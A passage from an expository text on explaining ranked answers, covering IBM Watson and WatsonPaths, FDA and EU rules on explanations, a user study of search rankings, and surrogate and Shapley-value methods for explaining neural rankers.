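A feature's contribution can also depend on the other candidates. DeepQA adds a standardised copy of each feature, which is the candidate's value minus the average across all candidates, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose there are five candidates, and a feature is 1 for the right type of answer and 0 for the wrong type. If only one candidate has the right type, the average is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, and that candidate's standardised value is 2. If four candidates have the right type, each gets only 0.5. This is sensible, because being the only candidate of the right type is stronger evidence than being one of four. But it means that a full explanation of one candidate's score has to describe the other candidates too.

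Some of the evidence behind an answer's score may concern a different answer. One clue asks which country travellers can reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts mention that the airport is in Pyongyang, so Pyongyang scores well even though it is a city. DeepQA copies Pyongyang's scores to North Korea as extra features, and training determines how much they count. The weights also differ between types of question, such as puzzles and questions about dates. One of the features may be the confidence from an earlier phase, and explaining that number requires examining another set of weights.

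### Argentina or Bolivia: the evidence profile

Ferrucci and colleagues introduced the evidence profile to show developers and users roughly how Watson decides between candidate answers. It groups the features into dimensions with readable names, such as location or popularity, and draws the strength of each dimension as a bar.

One example is the question of which country shares Chile's longest land border. The right answer is Argentina, but simple search scores favour Bolivia because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile. The evidence profile compares the two countries on five dimensions: location, passage support, popularity, source reliability and taxonomic evidence about the type of answer. Bolivia scores strongly on popularity, but Argentina has strong support from location, passages and reliable sources, and Watson ranks it first.

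The bars summarise scores that the system computed and used, so the profile is more faithful than an argument for Argentina written afterwards. They also compare the winner with its rival, including the evidence in the rival's favour. Anyone who knows that popularity doesn't affect a border's length can see why a simple search would go wrong.

Much of the calculation is missing, however. Ferrucci and colleagues describe each dimension as a combination of related scores but give no formula, so a reader cannot add up the bars to get the confidence or work out whether Argentina would still win without one of them. Grouping the scores also hides disagreement between them. If three passage scorers contributed +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, a bar showing their sum would stand at 0.3, the same as if each had contributed +0.1.

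The location bar could also mislead readers about what Watson compared. Watson's location scorers detect relations such as direction, containment and shared borders. Argentina and Bolivia both border Chile, so the existence of a border cannot separate them. The published example does not establish that any scorer compared the lengths of the two borders, though a reader who sees strong location evidence for Argentina would naturally assume so. The published profile identifies the evidence only by group name, whereas a MYCIN user could type HOW and see the rule behind a conclusion.

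### Why a confidence was not enough for doctors

On television, a panel displayed Watson's top three answers with a confidence for each. Gondek saw the confidence scores as an advance. He told Scientific American, in *It's Your Virtual Assistant, Doc. Who Is Watson?*, that typing any three symptoms into an ordinary database returns hundreds of possible diseases without giving a confidence for any of them. The article also mentions the hope that a list of alternatives would help doctors who become too attached to their first diagnosis.

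A confidence score describes how often answers like this one are right. A doctor cannot tell from it that the system overlooked this patient's kidney disease. A member of the Watson project similarly told MD News that delivering an answer is not enough when the aim is to support a professional's decision. *Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) accordingly describes a vision of a clinical system based on evidence. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) argues that doctors are justified in challenging and checking a system's answers because lives depend on those answers. Explanation was also the top demand in Teach and Shortliffe's earlier survey of physicians.

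Watson also reasoned differently from a doctor. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of slides for IBM, lists the steps of clinical reasoning, from the patient's story through hypotheses to a diagnosis, and describes Watson's reasoning as "shallower" but applied to large volumes of data. That approach suits quiz questions, because a single document often contains both the answer and the evidence for it, but a diagnosis more often depends on combining facts from several documents.

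### WatsonPaths and the patient with anaemia

WatsonPaths, which IBM built on top of Watson, splits a patient's case into small questions that Watson can answer and connects the answers in a graph. Lally and colleagues introduce it with the case of a 32-year-old woman who has type 1 diabetes and worsening kidney failure. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is low at 9 g/dL, and her red blood cells are normal in size and colour.

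Before designing the system, the team asked medical experts how they would solve such cases, and many of them drew a graph. The graph for this patient has two branches. In one, low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, and anaemia with normal-sized cells is normocytic anaemia. In the other, kidney failure puts her at risk of a shortage of erythropoietin, a kidney hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The branches meet in the conclusion that a lack of erythropoietin is the most likely cause of her anaemia. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2014) make clear in an earlier report, also titled *WatsonPaths*, that this graph came from the experts, not the system. It shows the kind of reasoning the team wanted WatsonPaths to reproduce.

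WatsonPaths first extracts factors from the text, such as the patient's age, diseases and test results. For a laboratory value, it looks up the normal range and turns "9 g/dL" into "low hemoglobin". It finds other factors with models trained on cases that medical students had marked up. On unseen exam cases, 71 per cent of what these models extracted was correct (precision), and they found 65 per cent of what they should have found (recall). These figures cover the factors and the links between them, such as the link between "no" and the symptom it negates. If the models found each of four factors independently with a probability of 0.65, they would find all four in only about 18 per cent of cases.

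WatsonPaths then selects the factors that seem most useful, usually symptoms and abnormal test results, and turns them into subquestions for Watson. A small map of medical relations, such as diseases causing findings, determines which subquestions make sense. For this patient, one subquestion could be "What does type 1 diabetes mellitus cause?" WatsonPaths adds several of Watson's answers to the assertion graph. Each node is a statement about the patient, and each edge is a relation between two statements. An edge's initial strength is Watson's confidence in the answer, and the edge can carry the source passages that support it. In a multiple-choice question, WatsonPaths also works backwards from the options.

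Finally, WatsonPaths calculates how much to believe each statement, treating every edge as an independent reason. Two reasons worth *x* and *y* for the same statement give a belief of 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is equivalent to MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules. A reason against a statement, worth *z*, multiplies the belief by 1 − *z*.

Lally and colleagues give no numbers for the anaemia case, so the ones here are invented. Kidney failure supports erythropoietin deficiency with a strength of 0.6. Belief in normocytic anaemia is 0.8, and normocytic anaemia supports the same diagnosis with a strength of 0.5, so this second reason contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Anaemia supports a rival diagnosis, iron deficiency, with a strength of 0.7, but normal-sized red cells count against it with a strength of 0.6, because iron deficiency usually makes them smaller.

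| Diagnosis | With all the findings | Without the finding on cell size |
|---|---|---|
| Erythropoietin deficiency | 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.4) = 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Iron deficiency | 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28 | 0.70 |

If the first step misses the finding on cell size, the graph loses both the node for normocytic anaemia and the objection to iron deficiency, and the ranking reverses. The remaining edges could all still be medically sound, so a doctor would find the mistake only by comparing the graph with the patient's notes.

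The actual calculation is more complicated because real graphs contain loops and exam questions have exactly one right option, so WatsonPaths estimates the beliefs by random sampling. Treating each edge as an independent reason can also produce errors. Lally and colleagues point out that fever is a finding of Lyme disease but has many other causes, so it is weak evidence for Lyme disease.

### How often WatsonPaths was right

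Lally and colleagues tested WatsonPaths on 500 unseen questions from medical exam-preparation material, of which 156 asked for a diagnosis. Random guessing would get about 20 per cent right. They compared WatsonPaths with Watson alone and with a simple search that counted how often each answer option appeared in 100 retrieved passages.

| | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
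| Simple search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson alone | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

WatsonPaths's improvements over Watson alone are statistically significant. According to Lally and colleagues, it does better when one factor rules out an otherwise likely diagnosis, when that diagnosis leaves a second symptom unexplained, and when a long case includes irrelevant details.

WatsonPaths still put a wrong option first for 52 per cent of the questions. In those cases, a user would have seen a graph, with source passages, that led to a wrong answer. An accuracy test cannot show whether a doctor would have noticed the error.

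### The graph as reasoning and as picture

WatsonPaths' graph is much closer to the computation than Wick and Thompson's reconstructed explanations. For most edges, WatsonPaths sent a question to Watson and used Watson's confidence in the answer in its calculation. As in Swartout's and Clancey's work, users' needs influenced the program itself. Lally and colleagues tried to choose, from the methods that performed well, ones that would make the flow of belief intuitive.

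But the graph does not fully show how WatsonPaths ranks diagnoses. The system calculates beliefs on a working copy of the graph, in which it may merge nodes or reverse edges. A trained model then combines the results of several calculation methods into the final confidence, so the final order of the diagnoses can differ from the order implied by the beliefs in the graph.

Users would also see only part of the graph. For one patient with Parkinson's disease, the complete graph had 333 nodes and 444 edges, and Lally and colleagues acknowledge that it needed editing. Leaving out weak edges can mislead users because weak reasons add up. Ten independent reasons worth 0.1 each give a belief of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which is more than a single reason worth 0.6. An edited graph could show the strong reason for one diagnosis and omit all ten weak reasons for the diagnosis ranked above it.

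Each of Watson's answers also comes from a ranking. If Watson answers a question about resting tremor with "Parkinson's disease" at a confidence of 0.73, the graph can show that number and a supporting passage. The passage justifies the link, but Watson calculated the 0.73 from many features and learned weights. The graph therefore shows fairly faithfully how WatsonPaths combined Watson's answers, but very little about how Watson arrived at them.

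The team also planned an interactive version in which users could correct the extracted factors, judge the evidence and add their own statements. If the system recalculated the beliefs after each change, doctors could run counterfactual tests, such as removing kidney failure to see whether erythropoietin deficiency still ranked first.

Neither report by Lally and colleagues includes a test of whether the graph helped clinicians judge answers. In 2014 they wrote that users found the method of combining reasons intuitive and that the display had received positive feedback, but they gave no figures. They hoped to measure its educational value in an upcoming pilot at the Cleveland Clinic's medical college. In 2017 they still called the interactive application the most important area for further work.

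Press coverage had presented the project as early-stage from the start. When IBM (2013) announced WatsonPaths, it expected the technology to help physicians make more accurate decisions faster. In *IBM, Cleveland Clinic put Watson to work*, Medical Economics described an early project meant to show the logic behind Watson's suggestions. MD+DI, a medical device trade publication, reported that IBM planned to offer it first to the college for teaching and simulations. In *IBM's Watson uses Jeopardy skills to become House-like medical diagnostician* (2013), Engadget expected Watson to remain mostly a learning tool and research project while development continued.

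### Watson in cancer care

IBM's work on cancer aimed more directly at practising doctors. In 2013 it joined the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to train Watson on oncology. *IBM Making Watson Show Its (Medical) Work* (Dice Insights, 2013) reports that clinicians and other trainers spent nearly 15,000 hours teaching Watson to interpret clinical information, and supplied more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages from 42 journals and from clinical trials. *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (IEEE Spectrum) describes a training process in which computer scientists and clinicians entered case studies and asked thousands of questions, and researchers adjusted the algorithms by hand to improve the answers.

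This kind of training makes a treatment ranking harder to explain. A treatment might rank first because of the published evidence, because the trainers preferred it, or both. An explanation that cited only journal articles could justify the recommendation well and still omit part of what produced it.

McGroddy-Goetz of IBM told MD+DI that doctors and patients could use the evidence behind each recommendation to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of their options. This is a vendor's description of how people would use the tool, and it doesn't show whether doctors who saw the evidence rejected bad recommendations more often. Independent tests matter because trials of clinical decision systems were more likely to succeed when the system's developers ran them, according to a review of 162 systems cited by Lally and colleagues. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business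 of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

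## Since 2016: what laws and professional users require

In December 2016, while IBM was adapting Watson for cancer care, the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave makers of medical software a commercial reason to show their evidence. The Act exempts some software that recommends diagnoses or treatments from regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. European laws and court rulings have since required explanations to people whom a system scores, such as borrowers and job applicants, and to businesses that appear in online rankings.

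Which reasons are useful depends on who asks for them. A doctor deciding whether to follow a ranked list of treatments needs evidence about the treatments and the patient. A job applicant ranked eleventh by a recruitment tool wants to know whether it used wrong information about him and whether he has grounds to object. An auditor checking whether a tool treats people consistently needs many rankings and often access to the model. A list of clinical trials may be all the doctor needs, but an auditor couldn't use it to check whether the doctor's tool ranks drugs differently for men and women.

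### Clinicians and the Cures Act

The Act sets four conditions, which the FDA, the US medical regulator, interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, not a patient. And the vendor must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA regulates software that fails any of these conditions as a device and may require clearance before sale.

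Ranked lists fit the third condition well. One of the FDA's examples is a program that gives a clinician a prioritised list of treatments for a patient's glaucoma. A program that names a single treatment normally fails this condition, because the FDA regards that as a directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

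For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the vendor tell the clinician, in plain language:

- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it suits
- which patient information it uses, and how good that information has to be
- how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results
- what is particular to this patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

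The FDA adds that clinicians understand a recommendation better when they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. It gives the same advice even for proprietary software. But the guidance is not binding, and a vendor may satisfy the Act in another way.

Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank approved treatments by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The FDA would not regulate the cancer program as a device, because it shows its user the basis of the ranking, the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the studies that most closely match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels. The depression program identifies the patient information it uses, but it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the closest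 studies or show the warnings, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

In another failing example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The vendor discloses this, but not exactly which patient information the program considers or whether separate cases were used for development and validation. The clinician also can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendations. A large training set therefore doesn't make up for the lack of an explanation of the individual result.

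Software for urgent decisions, such as the FDA's example of a sepsis alarm, fails the agency's test however well it explains itself, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases under time pressure. MYCIN would probably fail because meningitis needs urgent treatment, even though a doctor could trace its conclusions rule by rule. The National Law Review points out that many health care settings might count as time-critical.

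The fourth condition concerns only what clinicians can review. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but a vendor could still provide everything on the list without knowing whether clinicians read it.

### Interpretable output under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including tools that filter or evaluate job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output.

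Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. For a recruiter, this means being able to find out why the tool ranked an applicant eleventh and to interview him anyway.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

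Neither article specifies a form of explanation. A provider might argue that a recruiter can interpret the output using a rank, a well-calibrated score and clear instructions, without being told the reasons for a particular order. The Act's high-risk list also omits many professional search tools. The list includes systems that help judges research the law, but not the same kind of system used in a private law firm.

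### A credit score that contradicted its explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

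The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more. The company challenged the order, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019, but still gave CK nothing further. A Vienna court enforcing the 2019 decision appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

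The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that the person must be able to understand which data the system used and how it used them.

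The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted score that CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference and how it reached the real result.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it is harder to give for a ranking than for a single credit decision. Suppose a recruitment tool computes

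score = 0.5 × skills + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × test result,

and the employer interviews the top ten. The applicant in eleventh place scores 0.61 and the tenth scores 0.64. The eleventh would have overtaken the tenth if his experience rating had been more than 0.10 higher, or his skills rating more than 0.06 higher. But he would also have reached the top ten, with no change to his own data, if the tenth applicant had not applied. And telling him that he missed by 0.03 discloses something about another person's score.

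Under the judgment, a company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret.

This gives someone other than the company a chance to compare the explanation with the calculation. The Vienna court had warned that a company could otherwise supply false information without being caught. But the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to the material she would need to verify the explanation herself. Someone who receives a false but plausible explanation may see no reason to complain.

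### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but a vendor can't always avoid it by leaving the final decision to someone else. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract. The same argument might apply if an employer simply accepts the top ten candidates in a recruitment ranking, but it would be much weaker if the employer read every application and used the ranking as one factor.

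Article 86 of the AI Act is broader because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer that used a ranking to determine whose applications it read would have to explain the ranking's role as well as its own reasons.

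The start date of this right is uncertain. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave it as 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, then, the right already applies. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that the right therefore covers none before then.

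The right also depends on people asking for an explanation. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that official guidelines should require organisations to offer explanations without being asked, and should let people make a formal complaint if an explanation is inadequate.

### Online rankings

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Under the Act, these include systems that order the results of a user's search on the platform. A platform must name the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change them. If it offers several ways of ordering information, users must be able to switch between them easily.

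The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects the businesses being ranked, such as hotels on a booking site. Booking sites and other intermediaries must disclose the main parameters that determine ranking and why these count for more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. Both must explain whether a business can pay to influence its position. They do not have to publish their algorithms, or details that would let people manipulate results to deceive consumers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

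These rules require a general description of the system, like telling the hospital pharmacist that the search tool considers word match, source quality and recency. A hotel that drops from third place to thirtieth would learn which parameters matter, but not which caused the drop. The 2019 regulation makes one exception. If a search engine changes a ranking in a specific case, or removes a website, because a third party notified it of a problem, the site's owner may inspect the notification.

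### Which rules would accept a false reason

Suppose a tool ranks drugs mainly by how often a hospital's doctors prescribed them in the past, but tells the doctor that the first drug leads because of a clinical trial. The trial is sound and suits the patient. The explanation is plausible, and even a good justification for the drug, but it is unfaithful. The rules would treat such an explanation very differently:

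| Rule | Would a plausible but unfaithful reason satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | No. The explanation must describe the procedure actually applied. |
| Cures Act, as the FDA interprets it | Not fully. The trial helps the doctor judge the drug, but the FDA also expects the basis of the order and the variables that influenced it. |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Possibly. They require output that people can interpret correctly, and set no explicit test of faithfulness. |
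| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not, if the reason misstates the role of the system or a main element of the decision. |
| Digital Services Act and platform-to-business regulation | They would not detect it. A general description can be accurate even if the reason for one result is false. |

Not all of these rules would apply to a hospital tool, so each table entry is about the same kind of reason in the setting that rule covers. The entries for the AI Act are interpretations of its wording. Courts might well extend the GDPR's "actually applied" standard to Article 86, since an explanation that doesn't describe how a decision was made is hardly "meaningful".

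A rule against false reasons also works only if someone can recognise them. The FDA recommends providing the results of studies that validate the software's recommendations, but it does not recommend testing whether the reasons shown to the clinician determined the order. If a tool falsely cites a trial as its reason for ranking a drug first, reading the trial would not reveal the mistake. A counterfactual test would, because the drug would still come first after the trial was removed from the tool's data. Later research applies tests of this kind to the reasons that language models state.

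### What people ask for when they examine a ranking

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 21 people examining ranked search results. The researchers held three workshops of two and a half hours each in November and December 2025. Participants first checked TikTok against Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, then searched a copy of Wikipedia.

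In the first task, participants searched for "famous doctor" with BM25, the word-matching formula, and got poor top results. They then repeated the search with MonoT5, a neural model that reorders BM25's top 100 results, and found mostly biographies. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, BM25 scored 0.09 for this query and MonoT5 scored 1. A third task let participants switch between the two rankers, see where articles came from, filter the results and turn on an automatic "fairness" adjustment.

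Rezk and colleagues counted how often each theme occurred in the discussions and written notes. Three of the themes concerned what participants wanted from a search system:

| Demand | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Control over the ranking | 20 |
| Information about where the documents come from | 18 |
| A way to report or correct bad results | 9 |

These figures count occurrences, not people; another theme, relevance, occurred 22 times among 21 participants. The tasks encouraged such demands, because the researchers gave participants a diagram of the search system and asked them to mark where they wanted more information, control or oversight. The counts show that people readily make these demands when asked, but not how much they would use the features in everyday work.

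Only the middle row is a request for information, and it concerns the collection of documents more than the reasons for their order. The other two rows, which total 29 occurrences, are requests to do something about the ranking. Participants also asked for reasons, including what standards the system used to rank results, but several found it frustrating to see a problem they couldn't correct. One compared filtering the results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

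*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Juneja and colleagues with a similar result. Participants in that work wanted to be able to challenge search results and wanted explanations they could act on. They valued explanations for complex or critical tasks, but did not need them for simple questions or those with an unambiguous answer. This may help explain why physicians rated explanation so highly in the 1981 survey, since diagnosis and treatment are rarely simple.

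Knowing why a system ranked its answers as it did is different from being able to change the ranking. A lawyer who can restrict a search to one court's decisions has control over the list even if she doesn't know why the remaining cases appear in that order. A job applicant may receive an accurate explanation and still have no means of changing his rank. The platform-to-business regulation mainly gives businesses information, while the GDPR also lets people contest certain automated decisions and demand that a human intervene. Article 14 of the AI Act lets the overseer reject the output, but doesn't require a setting that changes how the system ranks.

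Neither group of researchers recruited clinicians, patent searchers, lawyers or intelligence analysts. Rezk and colleagues advertised on a university campus and enrolled people who had expressed an interest in the topic, mainly students and researchers. Professionals might notice more errors in their own field. They may also have to defend a search to a client or a court, which would make a record of the reasons more valuable to them than to these participants.

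The final workshop task tested whether participants would notice a manipulated result. Rezk and colleagues took a Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol", and inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into its title and snippet. MonoT5 then ranked it in the top five. Participants had come to regard MonoT5 as the more intelligent ranker and at first accepted its results. They questioned the biography only after the facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely at individual results.

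Some then asked why the page ranked where it did. An explanation that the page mentioned Tylenol several times would have been true and might have reassured them. To expose the manipulation, it would also have needed to show that the words "relevant" and "true" raised the page's score.

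## Since 2018: tracing a neural ranking to words and features

Explaining why MonoT5 ranked Helen Keaney's biography so high for "Tylenol" requires working out how much each word on the page contributed to its score. This is easy for BM25, whose score is a sum with one term for each query word, but a neural ranker's score is not calculated that way. Since 2018, researchers have estimated the contributions of words and features by changing a ranker's input and recording how its output changes. More recently, some have traced the computation inside the model.

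### Why nobody can read a neural ranker's weights

According to Saha and colleagues, text-processing tools until the early 2010s generally used features that people had chosen and could understand, such as words, their counts and the grammatical relations between them. Each feature had a weight. Even Watson's 550 features came from scorers that programmers had written for a known purpose. A neural ranker instead first converts text into long lists of numbers, and people can't easily say what any one number stands for. It then processes the lists with a large network, sometimes with billions of parameters.

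In a cross-encoder, a word's contribution also depends on the words around it. For the query "rail strikes", the word "strike" should count for a lot in a report about train drivers and for little in one about lightning. An engineer therefore can't look up a fixed weight for "strike" and has to explain its effect separately for each query and document.

The simplest method, occlusion, deletes a word and measures how far the score falls. It can miss words that have the same effect on the score. Suppose a report contains both "strike" and "walkout", and either is enough for a high score. Deleting one changes little, so occlusion rates both as unimportant, although deleting both would lower the score sharply. Other methods avoid this by deleting many combinations of words.

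### Fitting a simple model around one document

*EXS* (Singh, 2018) presents a search system, built by Singh and Avishek Anand, that traces neural rankings to the words in documents. It adapts LIME, a method for explaining classifiers. EXS makes 2,000 copies of a document, removes random words from each, and has the ranker score them. It then fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to predict the ranker's output from the words that remain. The surrogate's coefficients, shown in a bar chart, are the explanation.

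LIME needs a probability that the document belongs to a class, but a ranker supplies only a score. EXS therefore invents two classes, relevant and irrelevant, and offers three ways to turn a damaged copy's score into a probability of relevance:

- Top-k binary gives 1 if the copy scores higher than the document in place k, and 0 otherwise.
- The score-based method divides the copy's score by the top document's score, with a maximum of 1.
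- The rank-based method gives 1 − rank/k if the copy would reach the top k, and 0 otherwise.

In this invented example, k is 10, the top document scores 8.0 and the tenth scores 4.0:

| Word removed from the copy | Score | Rank | Top-k binary | Score-based | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "also" | 7.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| "union" | 6.0 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| "strike" | 3.6 | below 10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

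With the yes-or-no target, removing "union" counts no more than removing "also". The surrogate can learn that "union" matters, but only from copies that also lack other words and so drop out of the top ten. The score-based target preserves the difference, but it depends on where the ranker's scale starts. Adding 10 to every score would leave the order unchanged but raise the value for the copy without "union" from 0.75 to 0.89.

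EXS explains why one document ranks above another by using the lower document's score as the threshold. The surrogate then shows which words keep the higher document above the lower one. To show how the ranker interpreted the query, EXS adds up each word's coefficients across the top documents.

Singh demonstrates the system on the query "Rail Strikes", using Associated Press news stories and a neural ranker called DRMM. For one document near the top, "unrest" and "walkouts" were strong signs of relevance, and "jimmy" counted against it. "Railway" and "union" explained why that document ranked above a lower one. Singh concludes that deleting "jimmy" could make the ranker rate the document as more relevant. Anyone with access to the ranker could check this by deleting the word and scoring the document again. Singh calls the evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a single query.

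LIRME, a method by Verma and Ganguly, dispenses with the invented classes. As Anand and colleagues explain, it fits the surrogate directly to the ranker's scores. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) gives the quantity that LIRME minimises:

Σⱼ kⱼ (g(dⱼ) − s(dⱼ))² + α|Θ|, where kⱼ = exp(−distanceⱼ² / h)

s(dⱼ) is the ranker's score for altered copy j, and g(dⱼ) is the surrogate's prediction. The factor kⱼ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and *h* sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. The last term penalises large coefficients Θ, which pushes the coefficients of unimportant words to zero and keeps the explanation short.

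*TRIVEA* (2023), a tool for visualising rankings, also fits its surrogates to scores instead of ranks. A change to a first-place document can raise or lower its score, but its rank can only stay the same or get worse. A surrogate fitted to ranks therefore could not show which changes help the top document, the one users are most likely to ask about.

All these surrogates describe the ranker only near one document. Anand and colleagues report an attempt to replace a trained ranker with one simple model for all queries. Even with much more training data, the simple model could not reproduce the ranker's results faithfully everywhere. A surrogate for one document is easier to fit, but an expert who learns that "union" raised one news report's rank can't assume that the word raises the rank of others.

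### Shapley values for a whole ranking

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, object that explaining one document's score ignores the rest of the list. Their method applies Shapley values to the whole order. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. In a ranker, the features are the players. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the value is

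φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the improvement in the result when feature *i* joins S. The fraction weights each set so that φᵢ is the average of this improvement across all the orders in which the features could join.

Using the formula requires choosing what v(S), the value of a set of features S, measures. RankingSHAP keeps the features in S and replaces the others with background values, using the same replacement for every document so that the replaced features cannot favour one document over another. It then measures how similar the resulting order is to the original, for example with Kendall's tau.

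In the hospital pharmacist's search tool, this means giving all three passages the same value for any missing feature, which adds the same amount to every score. The tool's original order was B, A, C. If a tied pair counts as zero, the eight possible sets have these values:

| Features in use | Resulting order | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| None | all three tied | 0 |
| Word match | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| Source quality | B, C, A | 1/3 |
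| Recency | C, A, B | −1 |
| Word match and source quality | B, A, C | 1 |
| Word match and recency | A, C, B | −1/3 |
| Source quality and recency | B and C tied, then A | 0 |
| All three | B, A, C | 1 |

With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when it contains one. The Shapley value of source quality is therefore

1/3 × (1/3 − 0) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/6 × (0 + 1) + 1/3 × (1 + 1/3) = 5/6.

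The first term is for source quality alone, the next two are for adding it to word match and to recency, and the last is for adding it to both. The same calculation gives 2/3 for word match and −1/2 for recency. The three values sum to 1, the tau of the complete tool. Source quality therefore contributed most to this order, although word match has the larger weight in the formula.

Recency has a weight of +0.2, so a newer passage gets a higher score. Recency's Shapley value is −1/2 because sorting by recency alone would exactly reverse the final list. Removing recency from the complete tool wouldn't change the order, because word match and source quality already produce it. The pharmacist could easily misread the −1/2 as a penalty on new passages.

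The values also depend on what the user wants explained. If v measures only whether B ranks above A, source quality gets 5/3, and word match and recency get −1/3 each. Word match thus helps explain the whole list but counts against B ranking above A.

The values also depend on how ties are broken. Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, break ties by row order in the data. If the rows are A, B, C, this rule changes the values to 7/9 for source quality, 4/9 for word match and −5/9 for recency. They now sum to 2/3, because row order alone ranks two of the three pairs correctly before any feature is used. Anyone who publishes such values should state the rule for ties as well as the measure of similarity.

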